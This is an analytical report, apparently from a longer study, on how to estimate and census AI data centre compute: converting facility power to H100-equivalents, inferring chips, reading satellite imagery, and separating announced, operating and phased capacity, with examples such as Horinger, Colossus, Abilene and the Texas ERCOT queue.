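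The second formula uses half the speed that Nvidia advertises for the H100. The advertised speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications. As far as Epoch AI knows, most training of the largest models doesn't use sparsity.

A site with 100 MW of IT power, filled with Nvidia's B300 chips, would hold about 50,000 of them. SpaceX's filing lists 110,000 of these chips, under the name GB300, on 220 MW, which works out to 2 kW per chip, including server overhead.

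- 100 MW ÷ 1.14 (IT overhead) = 87.7 MW for the AI servers.
- 87.7 MW ÷ 2 kW (chip power × server overhead) = about 43,900 chips.
- 43,900 × 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second = 2.19 × 10²⁰ operations per second.
- 2.19 × 10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) = about 111,000 H100e.

The result depends slightly on which power figures are used. The filing also lists 110,000 GB200s, a slightly older chip, on 210 MW. At that ratio, 100 MW would support 116,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes a site with similar chips, and its ratio gives 124,000 H100e for 100 MW.

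A wrong guess about the generation of chip matters more. If the 100 MW site held H100s, it would have only about 69,000 H100e, so an analyst who assumed B300s would overestimate its capacity by 60% even with a perfect estimate of power. Epoch AI usually has to infer the chips from what the owner was buying, assuming that chips go into use one quarter after they are sold. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data centre that opened by the second quarter of 2025 holds Nvidia B200s, and that a Google one that opened in the first quarter of 2026 holds a mixture of two generations of TPU.

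The purchase figures are themselves estimates. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies, and adjusts the result slightly for what each spends on equipment. Some estimates of chip ownership come from the data centre census itself, so using them to infer the chips in a data centre could be circular. Epoch AI avoids this with SpaceXAI, whose chip estimates are based on its data centres, by not using them to infer the chips there. A company's purchases also don't show which chips went to which building.

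Buildings at Google's Omaha site hold very different amounts of computing for the same power. Epoch AI puts the first three at 79 MW each. It estimates that the first, which opened in April 2024, has 40,000 H100e, the second 48,000, and the third, from June 2026, 111,000. A fifth building with the same power could have about 400,000 in 2028, using newer TPUs. Estimates are cruder for data centres that have no chips yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects the compute of most of OpenAI's planned American sites from their power and the trend in chip efficiency.

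Even a published number of chips can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 is a module with two B200 GPUs, but Epoch AI finds that people in the industry who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Reading the phrase literally, as 50,000 modules, would double the estimate. A site's power can often show which number is right. At the power per GPU in SpaceX's filing, 100,000 of these GPUs would need about 218 MW of IT power. A building at Abilene has 103 MW, so it must hold about 50,000.

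### The same power with different chips

The cooling equipment at Horinger suggests that the four buildings with AI-grade cooling have a combined IT power capacity of 286 MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the whole development zone, which reduces the total to about 216 MW. Only three of the buildings were running in November 2026, and they account for 170 MW. The 76% is an average for the zone, so Huawei's own buildings may be fuller or emptier.

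Cottier and Bye then matched the buildings' opening dates to estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for the chips to go into service. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C is worth about 0.76 H100e, and they put the total at 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold, which they considered plausible for one of the largest AI data centres in China.

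According to Epoch AI's latest figures, Colossus 2 has 7 times as much IT power as Horinger but 18 times as much compute. The table compares both with two other American sites.

| | Main chips | IT power | AI compute | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 476 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 340 MW | 276,000 H100e | 812 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,184 |
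| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B200, B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,237 |

Colossus 2 has two and a half times as much compute per megawatt as Horinger, because its average chip is about three and a half times as fast and needs about 1.4 times as much power. If Horinger used the same mix of chips as Colossus 2, its 170 MW would support about 201,000 H100e.

The gap remains even at the top of the confidence interval for Horinger. With 141,000 H100e on 170 MW, the site would have 829 H100e per megawatt, well below Colossus 2 and about level with Colossus 1, where many of the chips are several years old. Assuming the same compute per megawatt in China and the United States would therefore overstate China's compute wherever its data centres run Huawei chips, but not where they run imported Nvidia chips.

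The gap in useful compute is probably wider than the table shows, because H100-equivalents compare only peak speed, and developers get closer to that peak with good software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

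### Choosing between six estimates at Abilene

Sources covering the same site rarely agree exactly. Epoch AI had six sources for the total facility power of each building at Stargate Abilene. Some reported the power directly, while others listed equipment or chips from which Epoch AI could calculate it. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. For all eight buildings, that gives 1,176 MW, within a range of 1,112 to 1,520 MW.

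The choice was a matter of judgement, but 147 MW fits other information about the site. Crusoe, the site's developer, reported 103 MW of IT power per building. Dividing 147 by 103 gives a peak PUE of 1.43, close to Epoch AI's usual 1.4. Crusoe also said each building would have 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the GB200. At the power per chip in SpaceX's filing, those GPUs would need 109 MW of IT power, only 6% more than Crusoe's figure.

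In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that six of the eight buildings had a total of 618 MW, which Epoch AI notes is exactly six times 103 MW. Oracle could have taken the figure from Crusoe, though, so it may not be an independent measurement. The calculation from chips is a somewhat better check, because the power per chip comes from a different company.

Another researcher could reasonably have picked 160 MW from the same six sources. A fixed order of preference would prevent that. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) ranks nine ways of estimating a site's power and always uses the highest-ranked available. Reported IT power and validated site power come first, followed by estimates from racks, floor space and buildings, with a count of accelerators near the bottom. The study multiplies by PUE only if the estimate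 is for IT power, to avoid counting the cooling twice.

Anyone who applies that order to the same data should get the same answer, which is an advantage for an official census. But a fixed ranking can't account for a company statement that is out of date or a chip count that is unusually reliable. The two methods also rank the evidence differently, since Epoch AI prefers a known number of chips to an estimate from cooling equipment. A national census would be more useful if it published every estimate for a site, with its source and date, next to the one it chose. Users could then see that the figure for Abilene might be 5% lower or 29% higher.

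### What imagery can't show

In late 2024, Heim and Pilz argued that satellite images would be of limited use for tracking compute because they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellite images cannot show GPUs, but argues that they can still verify construction and support a broad estimate of capacity. Its study suggests that images taken before the roof goes on may even show how many rows of racks a hall will have. Epoch AI's record supports the more optimistic view on power, but Heim and Pilz still seem to be right about chips. At Horinger, the cooling capacity came from imagery, but the number and type of chips came from sales estimates.

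Even a building's power can't always be estimated from its exterior. The standard data centre design of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says that one of these data centres can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design, which is a significant gap because Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI compute. The gap may shrink, because Epoch AI expects newer chips, which use more power per rack, to need cooling that this design can't provide.

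Other methods could help with such buildings, though none would identify the chips. A drone can take close-up video from an angle, and Epoch AI sometimes uses drone footage and thermal images to identify equipment and check whether a site is running. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that went into orbit in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks these would probably show useful heat patterns from buildings. A government could also search electricity records for customers with a high, steady load day and night, which *How to Catch a GPU* describes as characteristic of computing. It would need access to those records, whereas it can photograph another country's data centres without permission.

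Photographs also cannot show who is using the chips. A single site may run many workloads at once or have several customers, as Epoch AI notes, and rental deals between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 1, but under an agreement made in May 2026, all of their capacity goes to Anthropic, a competitor. Photographs of the site could not have revealed this deal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore separately estimates how much compute five leading developers use, wherever the chips are and whoever owns them.

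## Separating announced capacity from operating capacity

A national total should include a site's estimated power or chips only if the site is running, and much of the capacity in the news is not running. By April 2026, companies had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to connect 445.8 GW of large loads (customers that need 75 MW or more), mostly for data centres. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that 5.9 GW of this, or 1.3%, was drawing power.

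### Eight stages and how to prove them

A project can stop at any point between its announcement and its first paying customer, so a census should record the latest stage it has evidence for and the date of that evidence.

| Stage | Proof | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Press release or company statement | Everything else |
| Land and permit secured | Deed or lease, planning consent, air permit for generators | Power, finance, a customer |
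| Grid connection agreed | Signed agreement with the utility, proof of payment | Power lines and substation |
| Under construction | Builder's contract, satellite images of walls and roof | Cooling and electrical equipment |
| Powered | Grid operator's approval to draw power, finished substation | Chips |
| Fitted with chips | Securities filing, delivery records, owner's statement | Working cooling and network |
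| Operating | Metered load, heat in thermal images | Enough work for the chips |
| Actually used | Operator's records of how busy the chips are | |

ERCOT (2026) lists documents it can request when auditing Texas projects. They include purchase orders, to show that a developer has bought equipment with long delivery times, and a wire transfer, to show that the developer has paid its share of the grid works. These are better evidence than an attestation, which is only the developer's signed declaration. Outsiders can rarely prove that the chips are in place, so census-takers will often have to assume that a powered site with working cooling has them, and they should mark this as an assumption.

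Projects don't always go through the stages in this order. A developer that plans to generate its own electricity can skip the grid connection, and some developers start work before they have settled the power supply. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis describe a campus in New Mexico that Oracle told investors it would deliver in the first half of 2027. Oracle had planned to run it on gas turbines, but withdrew the permit applications in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells instead. The fuel cells still need gas from a new pipeline. Officials refused the pipeline company access to state land, and it has found no viable route around that land. Although the project had a site and a rich backer, Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029.

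A finished building may also lack the cooling it needs to run at its announced capacity. The developer of a New Jersey data centre for the cloud company Nebius aimed to have 100 MW ready by the end of 2025. The walls and roof went up quickly, but satellite images from 15 December showed workers still installing the second set of chillers, so only about 25 MW could run. At Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, images from October 2025 showed several buildings with no chillers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the company would miss its year-end target of 250 MW.

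### Why companies announce more than they build

Announcing a data centre takes little effort. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in June that a company only had to fill in an information form to join the queue for a grid connection in Texas. The queue grew from 56 GW in September 2024 to 205 GW just over a year later, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas to Study ‘Batch Zero’ of Data Centers by Late Summer*. By August 2026 it was about 474 GW, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. Experts told Utility Dive that much of the queue may be speculative or duplicative (*ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026).

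Developers file duplicate connection requests because they don't know which utility can supply them soonest. A developer that wants one 500 MW campus and asks three utilities for a connection adds 1,500 MW to the pipeline. Texas now requires developers to disclose any substantially similar requests.

Control of the land doesn't prove much about whether a data centre will be built. ERCOT accepts an option agreement as proof of control, and that gives a developer the right to buy a site without obliging it to. Knuhtsen and colleagues explain that the biggest companies routinely hold land in several places and quietly drop the sites that don't work out.

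The capacity announced for a data centre is usually its final size, which may be many years off. Elsham Tech Park in Lincolnshire is a 1 GW project, but its developer won't reach that capacity until 2037. The Cloudburst project in San Marcos, Texas, was announced at 1.2 GW, but the company promised only 50 MW for 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public forecasts that counted the whole 1.2 GW as due in 2026.

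Some developers announce projects before they have either financing or customers. In June 2025, APR Energy proposed a campus of up to 400 MW in Texas, with a first phase in early 2026, while still looking for partners to develop and occupy the campus. Data City, a 5 GW project in Laredo, Texas, was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) still lists it among the seven largest projects.

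Governments also publish their own figures. In July 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, forecast that the country would need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centres by 2030. He was estimating demand, not counting applications to build data centres, but people now treat the figure as a target.

Local opposition can delay or stop even a well-financed project. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 75 data centre projects worth over $130 billion were delayed or cancelled in the first quarter of 2026, while the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833.

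### How much gets built

Uptime Institute tracks 377 proposals for sites above 100 MW, announced between 2021 and 2025. Of the 250 announced from 2021 to 2024, 12% had an early phase running by January 2026. Another 37% were moving ahead but had nothing running yet, 48% were uncertain, delayed or stalled, and developers had cancelled 3%. The institute expects half of all the proposals to be built and half of those to reach their planned power, and concludes that 25% of the planned power will come into use.

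That last step counts no power from projects that open below their planned size. If all the projects were equally large, and the ones that fell short still reached half their planned power, the total would be 37.5%, so 25% looks low on Uptime Institute's own assumptions. Proposals from 2024 also make up 71% of the power planned between 2021 and 2024, and getting from a land purchase to a finished data centre can take more than four years. Many of these projects are unfinished because they haven't had enough time, rather than because they failed.

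MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* cites figures from the data company GlobalData showing that 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025 had not reached the construction stage, which is unsurprising for projects so new. More significantly, GlobalData gave only 31 of the 526 a high likelihood of going ahead, and builders had yet to start on 149 projects from 2023.

Sightline Climate, another research firm, checked whether capacity opens in the year its developers promised. According to a text that TMIA reposted, it tracked 190 GW across 777 projects above 50 MW, all announced since 2024. Developers had scheduled at least 16 GW of this for 2026, but about 11 GW showed no sign of construction in February, and a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline therefore expected 30 to 50% of the year's capacity to be late. In 2025, 26% was late. Axios'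 *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) adds that Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations, so these figures mostly measure delays. A census for the end of 2026 should exclude the late projects, though many of them might be running by 2028.

Several news outlets nevertheless reported Sightline's estimate as meaning that half of all American data centres planned for 2026 had been cancelled or delayed. Knuhtsen and colleagues call this uninformed. They say that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction in the United States, while Sightline found at most 5 GW across all companies. They also argue that no careful observer would have expected the missing 11 GW in 2026, because most of it was early proposals from inexperienced developers. Their own forecast of the capacity that the biggest companies would build for themselves in North America by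 the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months.

A stable forecast can still be wrong, and SemiAnalysis sells the data it is defending. But its evidence on construction seems stronger because it comes from satellite images and permits for individual sites. Reports also disagree about which region Sightline's figure of 5 GW under construction covers. Axios presents it as part of a world total, while the Bloomberg story that Knuhtsen and colleagues criticise presents it as part of an American total of about 12 GW. Much of the dispute is about which projects to count. Sightline's rates describe large publicised projects, while SemiAnalysis removes the doubtful ones before forecasting. Anyone who uses a completion rate needs to know which kind of list it came from.

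Knuhtsen and colleagues also suggest treating a project as past the riskiest stage if it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a definite power source and approved permits.

### Britain and the emerging markets

Computer Weekly's *Data dive* tested the British target against planning records. For existing sites, its journalists searched the public register of building energy certificates for very high electricity use and found about 190 likely data centres totalling 1.59 GW. For future sites, they used planning applications collected by Barbour ABI, a company that tracks construction. Applications needn't state a project's power, so the journalists often estimated it from floor area, which risks error.

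Adding projects that have planning consent and are due by 2030 brings the total to 4.9 GW, and including those without consent apparently brings it to 6.2 GW. Computer Weekly describes the 6.2 GW as unapproved projects alone, but only about 2 GW of the entire pipeline lacks consent, so that can't be right. Britain would therefore reach 6 GW only if planners approved nearly everything and builders finished nearly all of it on time.

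Even then, not all of it would be suitable for AI. About 77% of existing sites are smaller than 10 MW, and many are old. New projects due by 2030, with or without consent, total about 4.6 GW, so the country would need 1.4 GW of AI-capable space in existing buildings to meet the target.

Computer Weekly later compared its own figure for the British pipeline, about 8 GW through 2037, with the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's figure of about 2.3 GW. (The article prints 2.3 MW, but it also says British capacity will grow from about 1.7 GW to about 4 GW, so the unit must be gigawatts.) Computer Weekly considers the lower figure more realistic because the planning records probably include many projects that will never happen. If so, the 4.9 GW figure for 2030 may also be too high.

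The pipeline in emerging markets is even harder to estimate. *Emerging market data centre pipeline doubles current global capacity* (IANS, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings puts it at nearly twice the world's operating capacity. Cushman & Wakefield's growth figures imply about 32 GW operating in the United States alone, so twice the world total would be well above 64 GW. Yet the same figures imply only about 10 GW of planned growth in India, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil combined. S&P's list covers more countries, including some in the Middle East, and probably counts projects at a much earlier stage. S&P expects the share that gets built to vary widely, and to be higher where the grid is reliable, permitting is transparent and capital is available.

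### Texas checks its queue

Texas has gone further than most places in sorting its pipeline by stage. This was the queue in April 2026, as Data Center Frontier reports it:

| Status | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to draw power | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Drawing power | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

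ERCOT then replaced its one-at-a-time reviews with Batch Zero, a single study of all the large projects that could meet certain conditions. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) reported that, by 28 July, 315 requests totalling 274 GW had failed to qualify because they had no suitable study. Another 47, totalling 20 GW, had dropped out because the developer didn't supply a computer model of how the site would behave during a grid disturbance. That left 326 requests totalling about 205 GW. The categories add up to 498 GW, but six days later the governor's office put the queue at about 474 GW. The difference is four times the capacity that was drawing power in April.

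On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the grid connection process and a halt to new connections until the audit was complete. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, had planned similar checks for later and brought them forward. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects totalling roughly 200 GW, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

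ERCOT first asks the local utilities for evidence on each project. Depending on the type of project, this can include the lease or deed, equipment orders, contracts with builders, a contract with the future customer, and proof of a financial commitment of $50,000 per megawatt. Staff may also inspect sites where the developer wants power before April 2027. If something doesn't match, the developer gets a chance to explain. ERCOT removes a project from Batch Zero if it fails these checks or the developer doesn't answer.

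There are no overall results yet. ERCOT issued provisional classifications on 3 September, and its report is due on 10 December 2026, a week before the state's utility commission meets. ERCOT had reviewed 290 computer models by August, and about 18% were acceptable at the first attempt. The low rate shows that the paperwork was rough, but it is weak evidence of how many projects will go ahead.

The audit should remove projects with no land, contracts or money, but it is a weaker test of whether the rest will be finished. The financial commitment is about 0.1% of the cost of an AI data centre, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt. A check of the grid queue can't cover sites designed to run without the grid, and plans for the seven largest campuses on Uptime Institute's list include 45 GW of their own generation. It also doesn't establish which sites will run AI.

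The halt showed that a project can stall at the last step. In August, 17 large loads with an eventual demand of 6.6 GW had passed every other ERCOT check and were waiting only for approval to draw power. Counting them as operating would have more than doubled the total for large loads then running in Texas. Patel (2026) reports in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that the research firm BNEF estimated the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost developers up to $15 billion.

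### Discounting a pipeline

A planner who needs a figure for 2030 can't just ignore everything unfinished. The usual remedy is to multiply each project's capacity by the completion rate for its stage, meaning the share of capacity at that stage that past projects went on to deliver in the time available, and then add up:

Expected capacity = sum of (project capacity × completion rate for its stage)

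Suppose Ardenia also has ten planned data centres. The three sets of rates below are invented, because nobody has yet followed enough large AI sites from start to finish to establish the real rates.

| Stage | Projects (MW) | Total | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2,000; 1,000; 500; 300 | 3,800 MW | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| Land and permit secured | 600; 200 | 800 MW | 20% | 35% | 50% |
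| Grid connection agreed | 400; 150 | 550 MW | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| Under construction | 250; 100 | 350 MW | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Expected capacity | | 5,500 MW | 736 MW | 1,305 MW | 2,095 MW |

With the middle rates, the sum is 380 + 280 + 330 + 315 = 1,305 MW, less than a quarter of the headline total. The high rates give a sum nearly three times that of the low rates. Almost two thirds of that spread comes from the four projects that have only been announced, and the 2,000 MW project alone accounts for a third of it. Varying the rate for sites under construction changes the sum by only about 50 MW. Ardenia's officials would therefore learn more from one phone call about the largest project's land and power than from a careful study of the sites under construction.

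The expected figure can also mislead when one project dominates. The expected total is 1,105 MW if the 2,000 MW project fails and 3,105 MW if it succeeds. The overall figure of 1,305 MW is a probability-weighted average of these two cases and is far from the second. Projects can also fail together, as the Texas halt shows, so the actual capacity from even a long list of projects can still be far from the expected figure.

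A completion rate borrowed from another source has to match the list it is applied to. A rate based on the number of projects can overstate the megawatts built, because the biggest proposals may be the least likely to reach full size. Duplicates should be removed before the rate is applied, unless the rate comes from a queue with just as many of them. A rate that counts completion at any date will be too high for a 2030 total. Uptime Institute's flat 25% gives 1,375 MW for Ardenia, close to the middle estimate, but it would give the same total if all ten projects were only press releases, whereas the middle rates would then give 550 MW.

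Computer Weekly's figure of 4.9 GW for Britain is a crude discounted total that counts approved projects at 100% of their capacity and all others at zero. Counting them at 80% and 30% instead would give 4.6 GW. The total changes little because the capacity added from unapproved projects offsets most of the reduction for approved ones.

ERCOT considered a discount of this sort for its own planning. In spring 2026, the utilities' figures had produced a forecast of 367,790 MW of peak demand in 2032, which ERCOT (2026) admits few people in the market found credible. It proposed two ways to adjust the forecast. One was a "historical realization rate", based on how many of the computing loads due in the past had connected. The other, which it recommended, was to count the projects that qualified for Batch Zero. That seems the better choice for Texas, because the queue has grown more than eightfold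 since September 2024 and a rate from before the boom describes a different group of developers. But qualifying only moves a project to a later stage, so the 205 GW that had qualified by July still needs a discount.

### Announcements as signals of intent

Developers and utilities can reply that a pipeline is meant to show where companies want to build, not to count machines, and that grid planners need this information long before construction starts. In some cities a new connection takes seven to ten years, and several manufacturers of large electrical equipment have sold their output three to four years ahead, so a planner who waited for satellite images of a building would be far too late. ERCOT makes a similar argument. It acknowledges that some requests lead to nothing but, according to Utility Dive, points out that most of the projects are expected to be running by 2030.

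Developers' expectations are poor evidence, given how many missed their dates in 2025, but commitments that cost them money are more informative. AEP Texas, a utility, has 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030, and it requires proof of finance, site control and upfront money for construction. Buyers of on-site generators commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold their place in the manufacturer's queue. A company that has made these commitments has shown more intent than one that has only published its plans, although AEP Texas still warns that the timing depends on available resources.

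A census can include announced capacity as long as it has its own column. Announcements may help reveal a shift in plans, such as a move from one region to another after a moratorium. They are most misleading when someone adds them to operating capacity, or compares one country's announced capacity with another's operating capacity.

### Running but not busy

Operating capacity can also exceed actual use. Uptime Institute expects giant data centres to draw 50 to 80% of the power they are built for, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 60 to 80% for AI sites. The gap can come from empty floor space, computers running below full load, and cooling that a site needs only on hot days, so it doesn't mean that 20 to 50% of the chips are idle. For example, a site with 100 MW of total facility power and a peak PUE of 1.4 has 71 MW for computing. If equipment fills 90% of the space and runs at 85% of its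 maximum power on average, and the average PUE is 1.25, the site draws 68 MW.

The distinction matters most for China, where there have been reports of idle AI data centres. "Idle" could describe a hall with empty racks or a hall full of chips without customers. A census should leave out the empty racks but count the unused chips in full, since their owner could put them to work as soon as a customer appeared. For Huawei's campus in the Horinger development zone, Epoch AI used a reported figure for the whole zone, where 76% of racks were in use. That figure doesn't distinguish empty racks from racks of unrented chips. If the other 24% hold chips that nobody has rented, Epoch AI's method understates what the campus could compute.

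Whether to subtract idle chips depends on what the count is for. A ministry that wants more computing for its researchers might rent unused capacity instead of building a new site. An official judging export controls should count every working chip, busy or not, because a rival could use idle ones for a large training run at short notice. Electricity bills can suggest how busy a site is, but only the operator's records show how much of the computing went to useful work.

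## Recording a site that is built in phases

A large AI site can go years with some buildings running and others unfinished, so neither "operating" nor "under construction" describes the whole site. Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia had one AI building running in June 2025 and three in August 2026, and should have five in early 2028. A census that records a single status and capacity for the campus will be wrong on most dates in between.

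### Why sites open building by building

The parts of a data centre rarely arrive together, and the chips can come last. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators at a site it is building in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. These accelerators would need about 280 MW of IT power if each draws what Epoch AI assumes for the same model at Horinger. DeepSeek wants the site to reach gigawatt scale, so most of the planned capacity would still lack chips.

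Electricity can also come in stages. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Colossus 1 was receiving the first half of its 300 MW grid supply in May 2025, and the second half was due that autumn. Building in phases also lets the owner earn money from the first buildings early and put newer chips in the later ones, as Google has done in Omaha.

### Horinger, step by step

Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing at Horinger to 8 October 2023 and has tracked the AI buildings since then. The totals below are cumulative.

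| Date | Change | IT power | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 running | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| May 2026 | Building 4 running | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| August 2026 | Building 5 running | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| December 2026 (estimate) | Building 2 running | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |
| February 2028 (estimate) | Building 6 running | 351 MW | 141,000 H100e |

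Work on Building 3 hadn't begun by August 2026. One report suggests the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings, but this second phase is unconfirmed.

The steps are uneven. Building 5 added 83 MW, almost as much as Buildings 1 and 4 together. Building 6 should raise the site's power by 63% but its compute by only 36%, because Epoch AI expects it to hold Ascend 950DTs, which it rates at just under 0.5 H100e each, compared with 0.76 for the 910Cs in the earlier buildings. An analyst who assumed that compute would grow in proportion to power would forecast 169,000 H100e for 2028 instead of 141,000.

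Suppose three census-takers had each entered Horinger in March 2026, one using the announced size, one the planned size and one the operating capacity.

| Figure used | Buildings counted | IT power | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 50 | about 3,500 MW | about 1,400,000 H100e |
| Planned | 5 | 351 MW | 141,000 H100e |
| Operating | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |

Nobody has published a capacity for the 50 buildings, so the first row assumes that each would match the average of the five expected by 2028. The second row uses Epoch AI's projection from November 2026, and a projection made in March might have differed.

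The planned figure is more than eight times the operating one, and the announced figure is more than 80 times the operating one. The mistake would be easy to miss, because all three census-takers could correctly list Horinger as an operating site. An entry reading "operating, 351 MW" would give the correct status alongside a projected capacity that did not exist. Listing the site as under construction until Building 6 opens would cause the opposite error, leaving out about 216 MW throughout 2027.

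### Signs that a building is running

To be counted, a building must first look finished, with its cooling equipment, backup generators and car park in place and no construction under way. This isn't enough on its own. Building 4 at Horinger was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers. It had the towers by 5 March 2026, but a crane still stood over it and there was no sign that the cooling was on. Epoch AI didn't count it until an image from 12 May showed the fans moving.

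Moving fans are visible because many satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments. A spinning blade moves between those moments, which leaves coloured "ghosts" in the picture. Cottier and Bye found these on several cooling towers at Horinger. Fan motion is probably the best evidence from above that servers are working inside, but it isn't proof, because engineers also run the fans when they test a cooling system.

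Water vapour is another sign that a building is running. Cooling towers that evaporate water release warm, damp air, which can condense into a visible cloud. In March 2026 there seemed to be vapour above Building 1, which suggested that it was still running nine months after the first signs of operation. A lack of vapour is weaker evidence that a building isn't running, because the cloud is hard to see in warm, dry weather and air-cooled equipment, like that at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, doesn't produce one.

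Epoch AI also noted cars parked in front of Building 4 at Horinger. The Federation of American Scientists considers vehicles weak evidence, because they show only that staff are probably on site. They may be more useful for comparing neighbouring buildings on the same day. At Stargate Abilene in March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete but had fewer cars beside them than the two buildings already in use. According to a regulatory filing, Building 4 was due to be ready by then, but Epoch AI kept its count at two buildings and 206 MW of IT power.

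A site can be operating while construction continues there. In October 2025, the Federation of American Scientists found what looked like a storage or construction yard at Colossus 1, which was already operating. Census-takers therefore need to check whether the work is on the building itself or elsewhere on the site.

A company statement can settle the matter, but companies use "operational" differently. Epoch AI warns that some mean the site has started to draw power, while others mean the computing clusters are online. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the start of operations at the first building to 16 April 2026, based on a Microsoft post on X. In a press release on 23 June, Microsoft (2026) described the April work as start-up and the building as "now fully operational". A census dated 31 May would include 369 MW under the first definition and nothing under the second.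 It is best to record both dates and use the same definition for every site.

### Time for servers and an allowance for empty racks

The local government announced that a "completion acceptance filing" for Horinger's Building 2 had gone through around 23 September 2026, and called it a critical step towards operation. Epoch AI inferred from this that the structure was finished, and allowed three more months for installing the AI servers, which gives an operating date of 22 December 2026. If the work takes ten days longer than expected, 46 MW will move from China's 2026 total to its 2027 total.

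For American sites, Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, to cover interior work, racks and networking. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, it waits until there is evidence of both. A fit-out allowance should start only once the building has its cooling. For Building 4 at Horinger, adding three months to the date when the structure was nearly complete would have dated its first operation to late May 2025, almost a year before there were any signs that it was running.

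Even a running building may not be full, so Epoch AI multiplies capacity by 76% to account for rack occupancy. It counts Building 1 at Horinger as 42 MW, although the cooling could support about 55 MW, and Building 6 as 76,000 accelerators, although its reported capacity is 100,000.

A flat 76% occupancy rate is a rough estimate for buildings of different ages. A new building probably starts emptier than average and fills up later, so 76% may be too high in its first months and too low after a year or two. Census-takers should store full capacity and the occupancy rate separately, so that they can update the rate without estimating the building's capacity again.

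### One row per building

Existing trackers record some of this. Epoch AI has 576 dated entries for 96 sites, an average of six per site. Each entry describes the state of construction and gives the site's total power, and almost all give the number of buildings in operation and the site's total compute. A user can look up a site's capacity on a past date, but has to subtract an earlier total from a later one to find what one building contributed. IIR, a commercial tracker, keeps separate records for the campus, each construction project and each phase, and gives the megawatts and commissioning schedule for every phase.

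A national census could use one row per building, with dates for the start, completion and operation, a range for the capacity, and a grade for the evidence of operation:

- A: the operator or a public authority has confirmed that the building is running.
- B: the building looks finished and images show signs that it is running.
- C: the building looks finished, and the operating date assumes a period for installing servers.
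- D: the building is planned or under construction, and the operating date is a forecast.

Horinger's AI buildings would look like this:

| Building | Shell started | Structure complete | Operating | Grade | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | by Feb 2025 | by Feb 2025 | Feb–June 2025 | B | 42–55 MW |
| 4 | by Feb 2025 | by May 2026 | Mar–May 2026 | B | 45–59 MW |
| 5 | by Feb 2025 | by Aug 2026 | May–Aug 2026 | B | 83–109 MW |
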